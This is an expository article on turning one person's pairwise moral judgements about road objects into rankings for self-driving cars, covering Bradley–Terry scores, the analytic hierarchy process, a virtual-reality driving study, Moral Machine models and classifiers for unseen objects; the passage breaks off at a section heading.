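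At the best fit, each object's expected number of wins equals its actual number. If Ana has answered every pair equally often, the model therefore ranks the objects in the same order as their win totals. The model is more useful when some pairs have come up more often than others, because it accounts for the strength of each object's opponents.

When the model is fitted to the cycle alone, it gives the parked car, the deer and the dog equal scores, because each has one win and one loss. It therefore predicts that Ana will choose each object in a pair half the time, which is wrong if she would give the same three answers every day. Fang and colleagues point out that no set of scores can reproduce a cyclic pattern like rock–paper–scissors. Six objects have 15 probabilities, one for each pair, and the model must derive all of them from five independent gaps between scores. How much this limits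 its predictions depends on how often people's choices really form cycles.

#### Why consistent answers give infinite scores

Ana's fifteen answers also leave the child with no best finite score. The child won every comparison, so raising the child's score always makes Ana's answers more probable. At a lead of 5 over the adult, the model gives her choice of the child a probability of 99.3 per cent, and at a lead of 10, more than 99.99 per cent. Similarly, the cone's score falls without limit, and so does the middle group's score relative to the adult's.

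For the scores to be finite, a chain of choices must lead from every object to every other, with each step going from a preferred object to the one it beat. Lester Ford stated this condition in 1957, and *Asymptotic comparison of identifying constraints for Bradley-Terry models* (2022) explains it. Ana's data contain no chain from the adult to the child, because nothing beat the child. Only the three objects in the cycle are linked by chains in both directions. If she had been perfectly consistent, the model could not have given a finite gap between any two objects.

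Butler, in *The existence of maximum likelihood estimates in the Bradley-Terry model*, uses graph theory to analyse data of this kind even when some of the estimates don't exist. For Ana, the fit still implies a probability of 1 that she would spare the child over anything else, and a probability of one half that she would spare either object in a pair from the cycle. These probabilities are enough to rank the objects in four tiers, but not to assign a number to each tier.

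Repeating the questions helps only if Ana sometimes answers differently. At least once, she would have to choose something over the child, something from the lower two tiers over the child or the adult, and the cone over something. Choosing the cone over the child once would meet all three requirements, but she is very unlikely to do that. If she chooses the child over the adult 99 per cent of the time, it might take about a hundred repetitions of that question to get one exception.

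The usual alternative is a prior, or starting guess, for the scores. Newman's prior has the same effect as adding two invented answers for each object, a win and a loss against an average object with a score of zero. Every object then has at least one win and one loss, so all the scores are finite. The table shows Ana's results with this prior and with a weaker one in which each invented answer counts for half.

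| Object | Wins | Score with Newman's prior | Score with half the prior |
|---|---|---|---|
| Child | 5 | 1.7 | 2.4 |
| Adult pedestrian | 4 | 0.9 | 1.3 |
| Parked car, deer and dog | 2 each | −0.3 each | −0.4 each |
| Traffic cone | 0 | −1.7 | −2.3 |

Newman's prior implies that Ana would spare the child over the adult 69 per cent of the time, and the weaker prior implies 76 per cent. Both columns use the same answers from her, so the difference comes entirely from the prior. The tiers are in the same order under both priors, and with so few answers, that order is more reliable than the sizes of the gaps between tiers.

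If the program has an "equally important" button, it can count each tie as half a win for both objects. Newman also describes a version of the model, published by Roger Davidson in 1970, with an extra parameter for how readily the person declares a tie. In that version, a tie is most likely when two objects have equal scores and becomes less likely as the difference between their scores grows.

### Stating how many times more important an object is

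In the analytic hierarchy process, which the mathematician Thomas Saaty developed in the 1970s, Ana chooses the more important of two objects and also states how many times more important it is, usually on a scale from 1 (equally important) to 9 (extremely more important). Suppose she says that an adult is 5 times as important as a dog, a dog 3 times as important as a cone, and an adult 9 times as important as a cone. The program puts these numbers in a matrix and fills in the reverse comparisons as fractions.

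| | Adult | Dog | Cone |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Adult** | 1 | 5 | 9 |
| **Dog** | 1/5 | 1 | 3 |
| **Cone** | 1/9 | 1/3 | 1 |

The program next looks for a weight for each object. If it multiplies each entry in a row by the weight of that column's object and adds the results, the sum must equal the row object's own weight times a constant that is the same for every row. Weights with this property form an eigenvector of the matrix, and the constant is the eigenvalue.

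With three objects, the program can take a shortcut. It multiplies the three entries in each row and takes the cube root of the product, which gives 3.56 for the adult, 0.84 for the dog and 0.33 for the cone. Dividing each by their total gives weights of 0.75, 0.18 and 0.07. For the adult's row, 1 × 0.75 + 5 × 0.18 + 9 × 0.07 is about 2.28, which is 3.03 times the adult's weight. The other two rows give the same multiple.

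If Ana's numbers had been perfectly consistent, the eigenvalue would have been exactly 3, the number of objects. They are slightly inconsistent because her answers of 5 and 3 imply 15 for the remaining comparison, but she said 9, the highest number on the scale. The consistency index measures this inconsistency as (3.029 − 3) / (3 − 1), or about 0.015. The program divides the index by 0.58, Saaty's figure for the average index of three-object matrices filled in at random, to get a consistency ratio of 0.025. The usual rule is to accept a matrix if the ratio is below 0.1 and otherwise to ask the person to reconsider.

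Ana's cycle would fail this test. If she rates the parked car twice as important as the deer, the deer twice as important as the dog, and the dog twice as important as the parked car, then all three weights are equal, the eigenvalue is 3.5, and the consistency ratio is 0.43.

The test doesn't check for cycles directly, though. If each ratio in the cycle were 1.2 instead of 2, the consistency ratio would be about 0.03 and the matrix would pass. And if Ana said that the adult was 9 times as important as the dog, the dog 9 times as important as the cone, and the adult 9 times as important as the cone, her answers would be transitive, but the consistency ratio would be 0.48 and the matrix would fail. Because the scale stops at 9, she could correct this only by lowering one of the first two numbers. A program that needs a ranking should therefore look for cycles itself.

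The limit of 9 also affects the weights. In the first matrix, the adult's weight is 10.7 times the cone's, so a car that added up weights would protect eleven cones ahead of one adult. Ana almost certainly doesn't believe it should, and she answered "9" because the scale has no higher number.

### Systems that let the owner set the comparisons

Two conference papers from 2024 apply the analytic hierarchy process to self-driving cars. In *An AHP-Based Decision Support System for the Safety Prioritization Problem*, Culaste and Calorio (2024) propose that owners set their safety priorities before a journey, for the car to use when it can't avoid a crash. As a precedent, they cite earlier work that used the method to prioritise patients for organ transplants.

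Their hierarchy has three levels: criteria, safety attributes, and the alternatives the car must choose between. The criteria are legal implications, whether society would accept the action, the costs after the collision, and personal conscience. In a hierarchy like this, the owner compares items on one level at a time, and the program combines the weights from level to level. Suppose Ana uses a simplified version with two criteria, giving legal implications a weight of 0.6 and conscience 0.4. If protecting the pedestrian has a weight of 0.5 for legal implications and 0.8 for conscience, its total is 0.6 × 0.5 + 0.4 × 0.8, or 0.62.

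This produces a different kind of ranking from Ana's. An owner who cares mostly about legal consequences could rank a parked car above a deer because hitting the car leads to a lawsuit. Her ranking would reflect her legal liability as well as her view of what matters.

Culaste and Calorio tested the model on one hypothetical collision with one set of owner priorities. They conclude that the method can deal with the problem effectively, but a single invented case shows only that the calculation produces an answer, not whether owners would give consistent comparisons or accept the results. They call for real-world validation and assume that the car can sense and calculate everything the model needs. They also acknowledge that the criteria may influence each other, in which case a network might suit the problem better than a hierarchy. For instance, society's reaction to a crash and the crash's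 legal consequences are unlikely to be independent.

In *Dynamic Decision-Making in Autonomous Vehicles Using AHP and BOCR Models*, Stylianou and Rokou let the driver set a broader preference. Before the journey, she uses the analytic hierarchy process to choose between three driving modes. The safety mode reacts quickly to hazards, the traffic mode looks for the fastest route, and the comfort mode favours smooth roads with few turns. A second model then weighs benefits, opportunities, costs and risks, and switches modes as conditions change, taking account of traffic density, weather, road conditions, and how close pedestrians and other vehicles are.

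The driver's comparisons give this system a general preference for safety, speed or comfort rather than a ranking of road objects, so the car couldn't use them to decide whether to hit a deer or a dog. The paper reports no test scenario. Stylianou and Rokou list inaccurate real-time data and gaps in sensor coverage among the limitations, and warn that miscalculations when the system forces the car into safety mode could have unintended consequences.

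### Choosing between a tie, an order and a score

A tie is the right output if Ana says that two objects matter equally, or if she sees that her choices form a cycle and still keeps them. A tie is also reasonable when the program has too little evidence to rank one object above the other, but that tie should be provisional, since further questions might break it. The program should record which kind of tie it is.

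Several statistical methods produce provisional ties. Morel-Balbi and Kirkley (2025), in *Learning when to rank*, start from the Bradley–Terry model and place objects in different tiers only when the data justify the distinction. They reject tying objects just because their scores are close, since an arbitrary cut-off can't distinguish a real gap from noise. *Geometric mean-based pairwise comparison method with the reference values* (2026) groups neighbouring objects when the estimated probability that their order is correct falls below a chosen threshold. *Isotonic Bradley-Terry Model for Paired Comparison Data* (2026) presents a more flexible version of the Bradley–Terry model that can tie two objects when there are too few comparisons to rank them.

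A strict threshold takes many questions to satisfy. If the program starts by treating every frequency from 0 to 100 per cent as equally likely for how often Ana would choose the dog over the deer, one choice of the deer makes it 75 per cent likely that the deer is her usual choice. She would have to choose the deer four times in a row to raise that above 95 per cent. The same calculation would require four answers about the child and the cone, which seems excessive. A program that already has data on how most people answer could ask about that pair once and repeat questions only for the close pairs.

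Ana's answers justify an order once they are stable and free of cycles, at least between tiers. A strict priority rule needs only that order, because it doesn't use how much more important one object is than another. Her answers so far support an order of four tiers, but the program has only one answer about the child and the adult, so it should probably ask again.

A score needs evidence about the size of the gaps between objects, and the two kinds of score here measure different things. A Bradley–Terry score reflects how reliably Ana chooses one object over another. Most people would choose eleven dollars over ten every time, so the model would put an infinite gap between amounts that differ by one dollar. Likewise, if Ana always chooses the dog over the cone, that doesn't necessarily mean the dog is vastly more important to her. In the analytic hierarchy process, Ana does judge relative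 importance, but the accuracy of the weights depends on how well she can say how many cones a dog is worth. An expected-harm rule multiplies probabilities by these scores, so it should use them only if Ana has answered questions about the size of the differences and accepts what her answers imply.

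## Whether one number per object predicts people's choices

The Bradley–Terry model gives each object one score and predicts each choice from the gap between two objects' scores. It can't reproduce a cycle like Ana's, so its usefulness depends on how people choose. In *Using Virtual Reality to Assess Ethical Decisions in Road Traffic Scenarios* (2017), Sütfeld, Gast and colleagues tested the idea at Osnabrück University in Germany by comparing three models of choices between road objects: one that gives each object its own score, one that treats every pair separately, and one that gives all objects in a category the same score.

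### The experiment

Participants wore a headset and sat in the driver's seat of a virtual car on a suburban road. Two obstacles emerged from a wall of fog, one in each lane, and participants chose a lane with the arrow keys. They could keep switching until about 15 metres before impact, but they couldn't brake. Just before the collision, the scene froze and the screen went black.

The 17 obstacles were inanimate objects, animals, single people, and groups of humans and animals. The animals were a dog, a goat, a deer and a boar, according to Popular Science's *What moral code should your self-driving car follow?* The researchers added an empty lane as an eighteenth option to reveal mistakes, which made 153 pairs in total.

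Each participant made nine choices with four seconds to decide and nine with one second. The researchers kept the sessions short because long ones in a headset can cause nausea. They recruited 105 people aged 18 to 60, mostly students and visitors to a philosophy conference, and analysed the choices of 101. This gave 909 choices per condition, or about six for each pair. The researchers pooled all participants' choices to fit the models.

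The researchers excluded four people. One had partly misunderstood the task, and the other three had gone against the model's predictions in more than half of their trials. Those three may have confused hitting with sparing, or they may have had unusual priorities. Excluding people who disagree with a model makes the model look better, but the effect here is small. Even if the model had mispredicted all 27 of the three people's four-second choices, the best accuracy in that condition would have fallen only from about 92 to 89 per cent.

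### Three models of the same choices

All three models use the Bradley–Terry formula to turn a number into a probability. They differ in where the number comes from:

- The pairing model has a separate number for each of the 153 pairs, so it can represent any pattern, including a cycle.
- The obstacle model has one number for each of the 18 options, which the researchers call its value of life. The number for a pair is the gap between the two values.
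- The cluster model works in the same way but has only one number for each category of obstacle.

Each model also has one parameter for a general preference for the left or right lane and one for a tendency to stay in the car's starting lane. These bring the totals to 155, 20 and 7 parameters.

In the four-second condition, the obstacle model gave a boy a value of 2.76 and a man 2.12, a difference of 0.64. Ignoring the effect of lanes, the model predicts that participants would spare the boy in 65.5 per cent of direct choices between the two, since 1 / (1 + exp(−0.64)) = 0.655.

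The researchers derived the categories from participants' choices by grouping obstacles that had been spared about equally often. They compared groupings of every size from one to 17 clusters. When participants had four seconds to decide, the best grouping had five clusters: the empty lane, inanimate objects, animals, humans, and groups of humans and animals. When they had one second, the best grouping had four clusters, which didn't quite match these categories. The researchers used the five categories for both time limits so that they could compare the results.

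Accuracy was measured by fitting each model to nine tenths of the choices and predicting the remaining tenth, then repeating this until every choice had been predicted.

| Model | Parameters | Accuracy, 4 seconds | Accuracy, 1 second | BIC, 4 seconds | BIC, 1 second |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pairing | 155 | 89.33% | 78.77% | 1,349 | 1,564 |
| Obstacle | 20 | 91.64% | 80.75% | 557 | 771 |
| Cluster | 7 | 91.20% | 80.53% | 497 | 691 |

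The Bayesian Information Criterion (BIC) adds a penalty for each parameter to a measure of how badly a model fits the data, so lower is better. With 909 choices, the penalty is about 6.8 points per parameter. The pairing model has 135 more parameters than the obstacle model, which add about 920 points to its BIC, while its better fit subtracts only about 127. It also predicts new choices slightly less well than the obstacle model. With about six choices per pair, one or two odd answers can push the pairing model's number for that pair in the wrong direction.

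Sütfeld and colleagues concluded that one value per obstacle describes these decisions adequately. They had also expected differences within categories, such as a person's age, to matter, but rejected that hypothesis because the cluster model did just as well with fewer parameters.

The second conclusion is weaker than the first. In the four-second condition, the obstacle model predicted only four more choices than the cluster model, but judging by the BIC values, its 13 extra parameters improved the fit by about 29 points. By a standard statistical test, chance would produce an improvement that large about one time in a hundred. So differences within categories probably affected the choices, but the experiment was too small to measure them well. The researchers expected such differences to improve predictions with more data. Sütfeld and colleagues found that age mattered more than any other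 factor they measured in their 2019 experiments, which included many more choices between people.

### Lane changes and time pressure

Participants were somewhat reluctant to change lanes when they had four seconds to decide. The researchers' estimate implies that a participant would stay in her lane about 62 per cent of the time if the two obstacles had equal value. Taken literally, the printed formula and the coefficient's minus sign would imply a preference for changing lanes, but the researchers describe the coefficient as reluctance to switch, and one of their 2019 experiments also found a tendency towards inaction.

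The starting lane made little difference when the obstacles came from different categories, because the gaps between their values were much larger. Within a category, however, the cluster model's predictions can be based only on the lanes. Removing its two lane parameters lowered its accuracy from 91.20 to 86.36 per cent, so almost five percentage points of that accuracy came from the lanes rather than the type of obstacle.

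People made more mistakes with one second to decide than with four. When one lane was empty, they hit the obstacle in the other lane 2.8 per cent of the time with four seconds and 12.0 per cent with one. Each rate is based on only about 100 choices, because each participant usually met the empty lane once per time limit. The range of values in the obstacle model was also about half as wide with one second as with four.

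The reluctance to switch lanes disappeared, and the average number of lane changes per trial rose from 0.82 to 1.04. If people had simply been failing to press a key in time, they would have stayed in their lane more often.

The researchers couldn't tell whether hurried participants judged the obstacles differently or just pressed the wrong key more often. Wrong key presses could explain most of the drop in the obstacle model's accuracy, from about 92 to 81 per cent. If participants made them as often in every pair as they did when one lane was empty, accuracy would fall to about 83 per cent.

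Sütfeld and colleagues take the loss of consistency as an argument for leaving such decisions to an algorithm.

### Why high accuracy doesn't establish a ranking

Ana's fifteen answers contain a cycle, but the best single order of her six objects still agrees with fourteen of them, or 93 per cent. A model can therefore predict more than nine choices in ten for someone whose preferences don't form a ranking.

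The mix of pairs in the experiment made high accuracy easy to reach. Four of the 17 obstacles were animals. For any plausible split of the other 13 into objects, people and groups, between about 70 and 82 per cent of the pairs contained obstacles from different categories. A model that got all of those right and guessed at random on the rest would score between about 85 and 91 per cent. Most of the obstacle model's success may therefore come from nearly everyone sparing people over animals and animals over things. That shared ordering is much less useful for predicting Ana's own choices between a child and an adult, or a dog and a deer.

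The experiment also couldn't have detected a three-obstacle cycle in any one person. Each obstacle typically appeared only once in a participant's nine choices. Any two of the three pairs in a cycle share an obstacle, so the pairs would have to come from three separate sets of nine choices. The researchers analysed only two sets per person.

The pooled choices contained a cycle. In the four-second condition, the pairing model put the goat above the boar, the boar above the deer, and the deer above the goat. Pooling can produce such a cycle even if every participant's preferences are consistent. Suppose one person ranks the animals goat, boar, deer, a second ranks them boar, deer, goat, and a third ranks them deer, goat, boar. Two of the three prefer the goat to the boar, two prefer the boar to the deer, and two prefer the deer to the goat.

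The cycle may also be noise. If participants had no preference between these animals, the result for each pair would be something like a coin toss. Three tosses have eight possible results, and two of those are cycles, so a cycle would appear a quarter of the time.

Pooling can hide cycles too. If half the participants had this cycle and the other half had its reverse, their choices would cancel out and everyone would look indifferent.

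#### The man and the woman

For one pair, a man and a woman, participants' direct choices went against the obstacle model. The model gave the man a value of 2.12 and the woman 1.79, which implies that participants would hit the man 41.8 per cent of the time. In the four-second condition, they hit him in four of five direct choices. Five choices are too few to refute the model, because participants would hit the man at least four times in five about 10 per cent of the time if the prediction were correct. In the one-second condition, they hit him in three of seven choices.

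But other evidence is consistent with the four-second choices. Sütfeld and colleagues cite an earlier virtual trolley experiment in which people sacrificed the man in about 58 per cent of choices between a man and a woman. Both of the laboratory's 2019 experiments also found a clear preference for sparing women.

The model could get this pair wrong because it bases each obstacle's value on every choice that included it. The man and the woman each appeared in about a hundred choices per condition, nearly all of them against other obstacles. A few slips in choices against animals or objects could have put the man's value above the woman's. The same could happen with Ana's scores, so her program should compare them with her direct answers and ask her again where they differ.

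A value pooled across people may not fit any particular person. In the 2019 experiments, Sütfeld and colleagues estimated separate parameters for each participant and found that people differed considerably in how much weight they gave to age but agreed more closely on gender.

Later summaries of the 2017 experiment tend to present its results more confidently. Pucci and Gagliardi's 2025 review reports that simple value-of-life models accurately predicted decisions and that people preferred young people to old. The models did predict the pooled choices accurately, but the claim about age goes too far. There was only a hint that people valued the boy more, and the model comparison favoured giving all single humans the same value.

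### A test with fifteen million choices

The pairing model may have done worse than the obstacle model only because it had too little data. *Scaling up Psychology via Scientific Regret Minimization* (Agrawal, Peterson and Griffiths, 2019) avoided that problem by using 15.2 million choices from the Moral Machine, each between two groups of pedestrians.

Their simplest model gives each of the twenty types of character one number and adds up the numbers in each group. The gap between the totals determines the probability of saving one group rather than the other. Another version adds one penalty for having to swerve and another for pedestrians crossing illegally, for a total of 22 parameters. The researchers compared these models with a neural network, a flexible learned function with more than 3,000 parameters. The network used the same information about each dilemma but wasn't limited to a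 fixed value for each character.

With little data, the simple models predicted choices better than the network did. As the researchers added data, the simple models' accuracy stayed about the same, while the network's improved until it was higher. The choices must therefore contain regular patterns that fixed values don't capture. An experiment with 909 choices could easily miss them, so the Osnabrück result doesn't rule them out.

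Agrawal and colleagues then looked for what the simple model lacked. They closed much of the gap by specifying which kind of difference separated the two groups. An earlier version of the work, *Using Machine Learning to Guide Cognitive Modeling* (2019), took these kinds from the Moral Machine's design, which varied six features of the characters, such as age and gender.

A man and a woman might have almost equal values when each is compared with dogs or criminals. People may still strongly favour the woman when gender is the only difference between them, because the comparison draws attention to it. The five choices between the man and the woman in Osnabrück would fit this explanation. A single number per person can't represent this effect, because it keeps the gap between the man and the woman the same in every comparison.

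This evidence has limits for Ana's case. The choices came from millions of people, so some of the patterns could result from mixing people with different priorities. The choices also involved groups, and a fixed value per object may fail to predict them because people don't simply add up the values of a group's members. Neither explanation would count against giving each of Ana's objects one score based on her own choices between single objects.

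### The argument over using human choices in cars

Besides describing people's choices, Sütfeld and colleagues argued that moral judgement depends heavily on context, and that a car's ethical model should therefore aim to match human decisions in the same context. Geoff Keeling, then a philosopher at the University of Bristol, objected to both parts of this argument in *Commentary: Using Virtual Reality to Assess Ethical Decisions in Road Traffic Scenarios* (2017).

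His first objection was that even if people's intuitions vary with the context, it takes a further argument to show that what is right varies too. He took the researchers to be committed to particularism, the view that no set of general principles determines the right action in every situation.

Keeling's second objection is that facts about what people do don't establish what a car ought to do. Drivers in a collision have no time to think, but a car's designers do, so we can reasonably expect the car to make better decisions. He suggested starting from one of the best moral theories, such as utilitarianism or contractualism, which bases morality on principles that people could agree to. He thought this held even for a car that would keep learning, since a carefully developed theory seems a better starting point than a snap judgement.

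In *Response*, Sütfeld, Gast and colleagues (2018) answered that their experiment doesn't depend on particularism. They had matched the context in order to measure intuitions accurately, which makes sense whether or not general moral principles exist. That seems to answer the first objection, at least for the measurements.

They also disputed that their data consisted of thoughtless reactions. They argued that the two time limits had produced qualitatively similar results, and that participants with four seconds had agreed with one another surprisingly well. This reply is less convincing, because most of the pairs crossed categories, and people can agree that a person matters more than a goat without thinking for long. The agreement doesn't show that participants had considered the harder pairs carefully.

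The researchers argued more convincingly that a model can start with people's choices without copying them. Because each value has a plain meaning, a designer can change it, remove a factor such as age, or add rules that take priority over the values. They also pointed out that philosophers disagree about which moral theory is right, and that theories can have troubling results too. For example, a car that minimised total harm might steer towards a cyclist with a helmet because she is better protected than one without. They argued that utilitarianism also has no agreed measure of harm, and that observed choices could supply initial numbers or show where a theory conflicts with what most people think, for instance about the importance of animals.

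This position is more modest than the one in the 2017 paper, and holding it means largely accepting Keeling's second point, since someone still has to decide which values to keep and which to change. Peter König, one of the researchers, had made a similar point to Popular Science in 2017, saying that society must still decide whether to include moral values in the rules for machines at all and, if so, whether machines should act just like humans.

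## Placing new objects in the ranking with a classifier

Ana might pass a scooter rider, a guide dog and an empty pram on one drive, and none of them is in her ranking. She could rank more objects in advance, but no list will cover everything that can end up on a road. The classifier has to place the rest using what it learns from the six objects she ranked.

### Features and labels

The training data is a table with one row per ranked object. Each row contains the object's features and a label, which here is the object's tier based on Ana's answers. The three new objects have features but no label.

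| Object | Human | Alive | Mass | Mass on a log scale | Tier |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Child | 1 | 1 | 25 kg | 1.4 | 1 |
| Adult pedestrian | 1 | 1 | 75 kg | 1.9 | 2 |
| Dog | 0 | 1 | 20 kg | 1.3 | 3 |
| Deer | 0 | 1 | 60 kg | 1.8 | 3 |
| Parked car | 0 | 0 | 1,500 kg | 3.2 | 3 |
| Traffic cone | 0 | 0 | 3 kg | 0.5 | 4 |
| Scooter rider | 1 | 1 | 90 kg | 2.0 | ? |
| Guide dog | 0 | 1 | 30 kg | 1.5 | ? |
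| Empty pram | 0 | 0 | 10 kg | 1.0 | ? |

A 1 means yes and a 0 means no. On the log scale, each step of 1 multiplies the mass by ten, so 10 kilograms is 1 and 100 kilograms is 2. The rider's mass includes the scooter.

### Nearest neighbours

The simplest learner gives a new object the tier of the ranked object it most resembles. It can measure resemblance by adding up the differences between two objects' rows, and a smaller total distance means a closer match. The guide dog and the dog differ only in mass, by 0.2, so their distance is 0.2. The guide dog and the cone differ by 1 in being alive and by 1.0 in mass, so their distance is 2.0.

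| | Child | Adult | Dog | Deer | Parked car | Cone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scooter rider | 0.6 | 0.1 | 1.7 | 1.2 | 3.2 | 3.5 |
| Guide dog | 1.1 | 1.4 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 2.7 | 2.0 |
| Empty pram | 2.4 | 2.9 | 1.3 | 1.8 | 2.2 | 0.5 |

The scooter rider joins the adult in tier 2, the guide dog joins the dog in tier 3, and the pram joins the cone in tier 4.

Programs often let several neighbours vote, so that one odd example can't decide the result. With three votes, the pram moves up to tier 3, because its nearest neighbours after the cone are the dog and the deer, both in tier 3. The rider's three nearest neighbours come from three different tiers, so the vote is tied. Voting works poorly on Ana's data because only tier 3 has more than one object, so no other tier can get a majority.

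The result also depends on the units. If the program used kilograms instead of the log scale, the guide dog would be 10 away from the dog but only 6 away from the child (5 for mass and 1 for being human), so it would go into tier 1. By choosing the log scale, the designer, not Ana, decided that a tenfold difference in mass counts as much as the difference between a living thing and a lifeless one.

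### A decision tree

A decision tree sorts objects by asking one question at a time. The learner tries every question the features allow and keeps the one that leaves the tiers least mixed. One measure of mixture is entropy, the average number of yes/no answers (bits) an ideal questioner would need to find out an object's tier. For Ana's six objects it starts at 1.79 bits. Asking whether the object is human brings it down to 0.87. The best question about mass leaves 1.14, and asking whether the object is alive leaves 1.33, so the tree starts with "human". It then repeats the search within each group and finds that mass separates the remaining tiers. If it puts each cut-off halfway between the objects on either side, the rules are:

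- if the object is human and weighs less than 50 kilograms, tier 1;
- if it is human and weighs 50 kilograms or more, tier 2;
- if it is not human and weighs 11.5 kilograms or more, tier 3;
- if it is not human and weighs less than 11.5 kilograms, tier 4.

These rules place all six ranked objects correctly and agree with the single nearest neighbour on the three new ones. Ana can also read them and would probably object. A pram that weighed 12 kilograms instead of 10 would rise a tier and tie with the dog. A 4-kilogram cat would tie with the traffic cone. A 40-kilogram twelve-year-old on a 15-kilogram scooter would count as an adult. The tree's cut-offs happen to separate the six objects, but nothing in Ana's answers suggests that she ranked them by mass.

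### Learners that use a single score

Ordinal regression gives each object a score, which is a weighted sum of its features:

score = *a* × human + *b* × alive + *c* × mass

The learner also estimates a cut-off between each tier and the next. The Bradley–Terry formula turns the gap between an object's score and a cut-off into the probability that the object belongs above that cut-off. Unlike an ordinary classifier, this method uses the fact that tier 2 lies between tiers 1 and 3. The learner adjusts *a*, *b*, *c* and the cut-offs until Ana's six labels are as probable as possible.

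The classifier can't get all six right with these features. It needs a negative *c* to put the child ahead of the adult, because the child differs only in being lighter, but a positive *c* to put the parked car ahead of the cone, because the car differs only in being heavier. The gap in mass between the car and the cone is more than five times the gap between the adult and the child, so fitting gives a *c* of about 1.5. The numbers for "human" and "alive" grow without limit, as the child's score did in the Bradley–Terry model, because both features separate objects perfectly. The fitted model gives the adult a 60 per cent probability of being in tier 1 and the child 40 per cent, the reverse of what Ana said.

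A pairwise ranker uses the same kind of score but learns from differences between objects. For the parked car and the cone, the program subtracts the cone's row from the car's, which gives 0 for human, 0 for alive and 2.7 for mass, and records that the car came first. Ana's tiers supply twelve such pairs. The ranker is a Bradley–Terry model that computes each object's score from its features, so it can score an object that has never been in a comparison. It could also learn directly from her answers, without tiers.

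Suppose the program keeps the numbers finite by adding a penalty of half the sum of their squares. The fit gives 1.3 for human, 0.9 for alive and 0.4 for mass. The adult then scores 3.0 and the child 2.8, so the ranker makes the same mistake as ordinal regression.

| New object | One neighbour | Three neighbours | Tree | Ordinal regression | Pairwise ranker |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scooter rider | tier 2 | no majority | tier 2 | tier 1 | just above the adult, ahead of everything |
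| Guide dog | tier 3 | tier 3 | tier 3 | tier 3 | between the deer and the dog |
| Empty pram | tier 4 | tier 3 | tier 4 | tier 4 | between the parked car and the cone |

The learners differ most in where they place the rider. The tree can give higher priority to lighter humans and to heavier things because it splits on mass separately within each group. A weighted sum has to use mass in the same direction for every object, so the heaviest person ranks highest.

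### What the choice of features settles in advance

Replacing mass with two other features, "is a child" and "is expensive to replace", would fix both linear learners. They could then rank the child above the adult and the car above the cone, and they would place the rider with the adult. But the designer decided that childhood matters and mass doesn't. A different designer might have measured height, or whether someone was obeying the traffic lights, and placed the rider differently using the same fifteen answers.

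The guide dog is a harder case. Every learner in the table treats it as a slightly heavier dog. Ana might well put it above the deer and the parked car, since a blind person depends on it, but no column in the table records that. Adding the column wouldn't help by itself, because none of her six objects is an animal that a person depends on. The column would contain six zeros, and her answers would provide no evidence about how much a 1 should count. She would also have to judge the guide dog or something like it.

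The classifier can directly use only the features it is given, and it can treat any of them as a reason to rank one object above another. A model trained on the Moral Machine's factors, for instance, can use fitness to learn that an athlete should be spared over a heavier person, but it can't learn that a person with a guide dog might find it harder to jump aside.

A vision-language model, which takes in pictures as well as text, might leave the designer with less to do. It could detect a dog's harness or a blanket in a pram from a camera image, even if no one had planned a column for it. Someone would still have to choose which of the model's many descriptions the classifier uses, because six labels are too few to show which ones are relevant. If the model ranked the object directly, the rank would reflect what the model learned in training, which might have little to do with Ana's priorities.

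### A ranker that has nothing to do with moral priority

Ranking road users is also an ordinary engineering task. *Agent Prioritization for Autonomous Navigation* (Refaat, Ding and colleagues, 2019) describes a ranker from Waymo that orders the people and vehicles around a car by how much they affect its planned path. The car can't run its most demanding prediction models on everyone in sight, so it runs them on those at the top of the list. A child standing well back from the road could rank far below a lorry about to change lanes.

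The researchers labelled the training data automatically. They ran the planning software on recorded drives, measured how much each road user changed the plan, and then classed each one as most relevant, relevant or less relevant. The features included distance, speed, the time until the paths would meet, and whether the road user was a cyclist, a car, a pedestrian or a child.

Those groups have the same form as Ana's tiers. The ranker learned from pairs taken from different groups, so it was never trained to order two equally relevant road users. The researchers compared it with a version that learned each road user's group separately, using the same hand-designed features. The pairwise version put a road user from the most relevant group first in 78 per cent of cases, compared with 36 per cent for the separate version and 22 per cent for a simple rule based mainly on who would reach the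 car's path soonest. The two learned versions were much closer on a measure covering the first ten places, scoring 0.87 and 0.84 out of 1.

This is good evidence for learning from pairs when the aim is to get the top of a list right. Ana's program may not gain as much, because Waymo's ranker learned from about 54 million rounds of planning and could use trees with up to fourteen levels of questions. Ana's data is only enough for two or three levels.

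### Testing on objects the learner has never seen

Predictive accuracy depends on which answers are held out for testing. Suppose the program holds out Ana's choice of the dog over the cone, trains the classifier on her other fourteen answers, and predicts the missing one. The dog and the cone each appear in four of those fourteen answers, which is enough to place both roughly in the ranking. A correct prediction would show that her answers are consistent with one another, but not that the classifier can place a scooter rider, about whom she has said nothing.

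The better test holds back a whole object. The program removes the child and all five answers about her, trains on the rest, and predicts where the child belongs. It then puts the child back and does the same with the next object. For the single nearest neighbour, the results are:

| Object held back | Nearest remaining object | Predicted tier | Ana's tier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Child | adult | 2 | 1 |
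| Adult pedestrian | child | 1 | 2 |
| Dog | deer | 3 | 3 |
| Deer | dog | 3 | 3 |
| Parked car | deer | 3 | 3 |
| Traffic cone | dog | 3 | 4 |

The classifier places three of the six test objects in the right tier. A program that ignored the features and always answered "tier 3" would also get three right, so the test gives no reason to trust the classifier with new objects. It places the parked car correctly only by luck, because the car's nearest neighbour is a deer.

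Part of the trouble is that the child is the only object in tier 1. When she is held out, a classifier that returns tiers has no example of tier 1 to learn from, so it can't predict that tier. The test is fairer for a pairwise ranker, which can place the child above every object it has seen. Retrained without the child, the ranker described above gets four of the five comparisons right, and its only error is placing the adult above the child.

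Near-duplicates can make even this test too easy. If Ana had judged a terrier, a spaniel and a poodle, the program could easily place each one from the other two, so it should hold back all three at once. Refaat and colleagues took a similar precaution by drawing their test data from different recorded drives than their training data. Two moments a fraction of a second apart in one drive are nearly the same, so the second would be too easy a test for a ranker trained on the first.

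#### Why a few labels support only a few features

With few objects, irrelevant features can look useful by chance. Suppose a designer adds a yes/no feature and sets its values by tossing a coin for each of Ana's six objects. The feature has a 1 in 32 chance of perfectly separating the child and the adult from the other four objects, and if it does, a tree might use it instead of "human". With twenty such features, the chance that at least one separates the two groups is 47 per cent.

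With twenty objects, that accident is very unlikely, since a feature assigned by coin toss would match a given division of them only once in about 524,000 tries. Combinations of features are still a problem. If there are as many features as objects, and none can be calculated from the others, a weighted sum can reproduce any order of the objects, even a random one. We would then learn nothing about Ana from a perfect fit. Her answers seem to support only about two or three features for six objects, and perhaps four or five for twenty. More answers about the same objects would make their places in the ranking more certain but would not justify using more features.

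### Asking instead of guessing

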